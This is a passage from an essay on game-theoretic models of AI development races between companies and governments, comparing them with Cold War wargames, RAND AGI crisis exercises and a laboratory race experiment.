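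The zeros depend on the numbers chosen. If µ is 1 instead of 2, the three average risks are 50, 67 and 67 percent. With five teams and µ at 2, they are 60, 67 and 67 percent, so information matters much less than the number of competitors. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but showing teams each other's capabilities can be safer than showing each team only its own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67 percent if both capabilities are public and 78 percent if each is private. Armstrong and colleagues suggest secrecy only in some situations, and warn that it can hinder trust between teams.

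### What newer models change

The teams in the 2013 model have to race, and they choose their precautions only once. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that this model leaves out the incentives behind decisions to invest. Their model, published by RAND, covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries simultaneously decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate and take fewer precautions.

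If the countries think coming first is worth the added risk, they will probably accelerate. If they don't, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. In the basic version of the model, exactly one country always develops AGI, so the two can't agree to leave it unbuilt.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players may race even when they risk a disaster that would hit both sides, however large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment by either side brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000, and that going first is worth 40 more than going second. A government that is certain its rival will deploy has an expected loss of 100 from the disaster whatever it does, so it does better by going first. Making the disaster ten times worse wouldn't change that choice, because the expected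 loss would still be the same either way. The Japanese leaders whom Davis studied reasoned a little like this in 1941.

The answer changes if one side's restraint leads the other to hold back too, because stopping then saves the 100. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether a shared disaster deters a government therefore depends heavily on how it expects the other to respond if it stops.

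*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the model each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, while adding a shared risk that accumulates over time can create conditions for cooperation.

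*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g, slower than the firms' maximum speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

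Racing and keeping to a safe pace can both be equilibria in this model. The result depends on how the "effective hazard", a measure of the risk from racing, compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. Above 1, a firm does better to slow down at least briefly, even against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, the same firms with the same payoffs may either race or keep to a safe pace.

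Their example has a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead. Against a rival that never slows down, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing, and 0.3396 by keeping to a safe pace until the rival catches up and then racing. The difference is 1.5 percent, so a small error in the payoffs could reverse the prediction. Even with exact payoffs, the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach. Schelling thought an analyst could not answer this kind of question alone. People playing the game could help to answer it.

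*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead separates three motives for racing. A company may race because it discounts the future, because part of the harm would fall on others, or because it wants to win the contest. Reducing the prize for coming first would weaken only the last motive.

### When information helps

Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model's. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so a mutual slowdown is harder to sustain.

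With the same profit figures, the example's discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, keeping pace is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and starts racing, but 0.417 if the rival never notices. A firm therefore gains from cheating only if it can hide its progress for long enough.

Both conclusions can be right because the models differ in what competitors learn and how they can respond. In the 2013 model, a team learns how capable its rival is and then makes a single choice. In the 2026 model, a firm learns whether its rival is still holding back, and can race if it isn't. A rule requiring companies to publish their progress might therefore strengthen an existing agreement to slow down, but make a close race more dangerous without one.

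The crisis games add a third kind of information, about what the other side wants and how far it will go. In RAND's three escalating games, it was dangerous that Blue didn't know what would make Red stop, but in the Berlin games, both teams stayed calm partly because neither saw the tougher half of the other's plans. So the Cold War record doesn't support a general rule that more information is safer. It suggests that a race model should represent knowledge of capabilities, conduct and intentions separately, rather than as a single quantity.

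### Assumptions and the plays that would count against them

The table pairs some common assumptions of race models with Cold War episodes that give reason to doubt them. No model makes all of these assumptions. For example, Root adds sabotage to the usual options, and Fudenberg and Koh allow for hidden progress.

| Assumption | Cold War warning | Play that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each competitor is a single decision-maker | In the South Flank Exercise, Blue's political and military pairs lacked each other's information | A company's leaders agree to slow down, but its researchers or its government keep going |
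| The options are fixed | In the Berlin games, teams avoided both war and retreat by making mild moves | Teams use an unlisted move, such as a merger or the theft of a rival's AI, and it changes who wins or how safely |
| Everyone knows the payoffs | In the SIGMA games, Red valued winning the South above protecting its industry | Players with the same briefing disagree about what coming first is worth, and choose opposite policies |
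| Each side reads signals correctly | In Proud Prophet, neither side trusted the other's messages about limited aims | One team slows down to invite restraint, and its rival sees weakness or a trick and speeds up |
| Institutions make no difference | In the four-government Berlin game, an agreed procedure led officials to argue about which stage they had reached | Adding inspectors or an agreed threshold changes what teams do, although their payoffs stay the same |
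| Knowing more about rivals raises the danger | In RAND's crisis games, Blue escalated partly because it could not tell what would stop Red | Teams that can see each other's progress take more precautions than teams that can't |

A modeller could quantify some of these gaps. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down against a rival that never slows down. By the same formulas, the payoff from slowing down is about 0.370 if the rival catches up and then keeps pace too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of that response is above about 17 percent. If rivals repeatedly misread a slowdown in a wargame, the modeller would have reason to lower the estimate of that chance and could leave the rest of the model unchanged.

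The assumption that a company is a single decision-maker may be harder to fix. Teams in the Berlin games often compromised by taking mild action at once and promising tough action later. An AI company might do the reverse, training a powerful system now and promising to stop if later tests reveal a danger. Its rivals would see the training but might not believe the promise, so each company would look more reckless than it meant to be. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a game could test it by splitting each company's team into two groups with different duties.

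### People who have played AI races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players act for the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over about four years. Players often made international agreements that were hard to maintain, and cyber attacks and unexpected crises changed the course of the race. The evidence came mainly from the facilitators' experience, so it is more useful for finding processes missing from a model than for measuring how common they are. The facilitators used this evidence to give practical advice and did not produce a revised formal model.

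RAND's exercises are shorter, at two hours each. Girven, who works on them at RAND, reports 52 plays of nine AGI crisis scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of about thirteen players per play. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

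*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six plays of a scenario in which players advised the American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. A leading American company then asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it considered AGI. Players who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

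This disagreement contradicts the assumption, in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, that everyone has the same view of the benefits of coming first and the risks of accelerating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accelerating adds 30 points of risk, and that one official values coming first at 50 points and another at 10. Each official has a strong preference, and the policy depends on who wins the argument. A model that uses the average value, 30, would predict that their government is indifferent between the two policies.

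Abraham and colleagues thank Joel Predd, who co-wrote the Two Moonshots report, for feedback on their model. But their review of earlier work covers theories and formal models, and includes none of RAND's AGI games. The published lessons from Two Moonshots are about what the government should learn to do, such as checking a company's technical claims quickly. They do not include changes to a formal model.

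The exercise also could not show how a race between two sides would develop, because every player was on the American side. The Chinese programme was part of the scenario, so there was no Chinese team to misread an American decision or do something unexpected. With only one group making decisions, Two Moonshots was not a game by Schelling's definition. It is still useful evidence of how much informed people can differ in judging the same payoffs.

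RAND has used similar formats for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four plays in which participants formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 participants and proposes better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread. These results are about preparing a government, and few parts of a race model could represent them.

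The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also holds tabletop exercises. In one, the organisers made China's leaders competent and very worried about AI, and had them treat both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Changing a team's aims like this is a useful way to test whether a result depends on those aims, and Schelling's organisers never tried it in the Berlin games.

### A model that changed after people played it

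The clearest case of people's play leading to a new race model is the laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The study recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company in a race against one other player. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

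The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices they had made. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

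The rules may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safely get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race and has 110.4 points. In the 90 percent version, the player has a 10 percent chance of losing all of them, so the expected score is about 99. In the 60 percent version, the chance is about 7 percent and the expected score is 103. One unsafe choice is therefore very attractive in both versions, although the difference in risk between the versions is much larger for a player who makes only unsafe choices.

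Players reacted most clearly to their rival's last choice. If it was unsafe, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round nearly doubled. Red's tit-for-tat in RAND's crisis games was similar, though Red matched military moves rather than risks.

The paper's title comes from the claim that falling behind made people less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, being further ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices, but the association was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

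They then built a model with four kinds of player. One always chooses the safe option, and another always chooses the unsafe one. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts safely and the other unsafely. Many earlier race models left out this last kind. The new model reproduces the general pattern of unsafe choices across the three levels of risk.

However, the model fits best with settings that make behaviour very noisy, and the researchers fitted it to the same data that had suggested the copying strategies. None of its four kinds of player responds to who is ahead. Data from a new group of players would be a fairer test. The researchers could also hide each player's progress from the rival in half the races. More precautions in those races would support the 2013 claim about information, and fewer would count against it.

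Language models would be a poor substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same race game. The paper also extends the game to more than two companies, a version that would be worth trying with people.

### Where the analogy with the Cold War is weak

Most of the Cold War games had two main sides, while an AI race may involve several companies as well as governments. Six rivals have fifteen pairwise relationships to manage instead of one. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed in 2026 that splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed. Evidence about how two sides interpreted each other can't show whether five companies would keep an agreement after a sixth refused to join.

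AI companies also gain capability and profit gradually. In the Berlin games, players held back before American and Soviet soldiers shot at each other, a line everyone could recognise, but another month of AI development crosses no such line. The 2013 model has a single winner, and Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sudden change from existing AI, so both fit gradual progress poorly. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits it better because its firms earn money and create risk throughout the race.

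Even if a threshold for AGI exists, people may disagree about when a company has crossed it. The players in Two Moonshots had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and their definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that ambiguity before AGI arrives raises the risk of miscalculation. An agreement to stop at a threshold could easily produce the same argument about stages that the four-government Berlin procedure did.

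The fear that restrained many Cold War players may also be weaker in an AI race if people disagree about how much the danger matters. Cold War players disagreed about how a war might start, but nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. In Two Moonshots, some players thought the danger to humanity mattered less than falling behind China.

There is also no settled doctrine for an AI race. Proud Prophet could contradict NATO's plans because those plans included a specific prediction. AI companies publish safety policies but can amend them, and rival governments have no agreed plan for responding to each other's AGI. A surprising result in an AI game may therefore contradict only the organisers' own expectations.

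Those expectations can shape both the game and the model. Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese crash programme, so its players' discussion of a race is not evidence that governments would see AI development as one. The same problem weakened the finding about reinforcements in RAND's crisis games of the 1960s. If a modeller and a game's organisers both believe in a first-mover advantage, a game result that matches the model is not independent support for it. The game would be a harder test of the model if people who doubt that advantage wrote some of the scenarios.

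### Watching the companies

AI race modellers have a large advantage over Cold War strategists because they can watch AI companies make real decisions about speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

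In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. The delay is evidence against the simplest expectation, that a company in a race will never slow down unless its rivals do so first.

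The six-week delay may have changed very little, though. In their December response to Amodei, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm has a single speed, so a firm that would otherwise have raced loses six weeks of progress by pausing for six weeks. A model of this delay would need separate speeds for at least two activities, large training runs and research. The forecasters' estimate comes from a model rather than a measurement of the delay's effect, but it is a reason to try this change.

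The rivals' behaviour over the following months will be more informative than the announcement. If they also delay large training runs, that would fit an equilibrium in which firms keep pace with safety. If they use the six weeks to catch up, that would look more like a race. One delay couldn't show which is right, because companies also change their schedules for technical and commercial reasons, and outsiders can't easily see progress on unreleased models.

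We also can't yet observe what companies and governments would do after an AI disaster, or in the hours when one seemed imminent. AI wargames would be most useful for studying those decisions, as Proud Prophet was for studying decisions after the first nuclear shells were fired. The games could have separate teams for the rival companies and governments. Researchers could study the ordinary pace of development using evidence from the companies instead.
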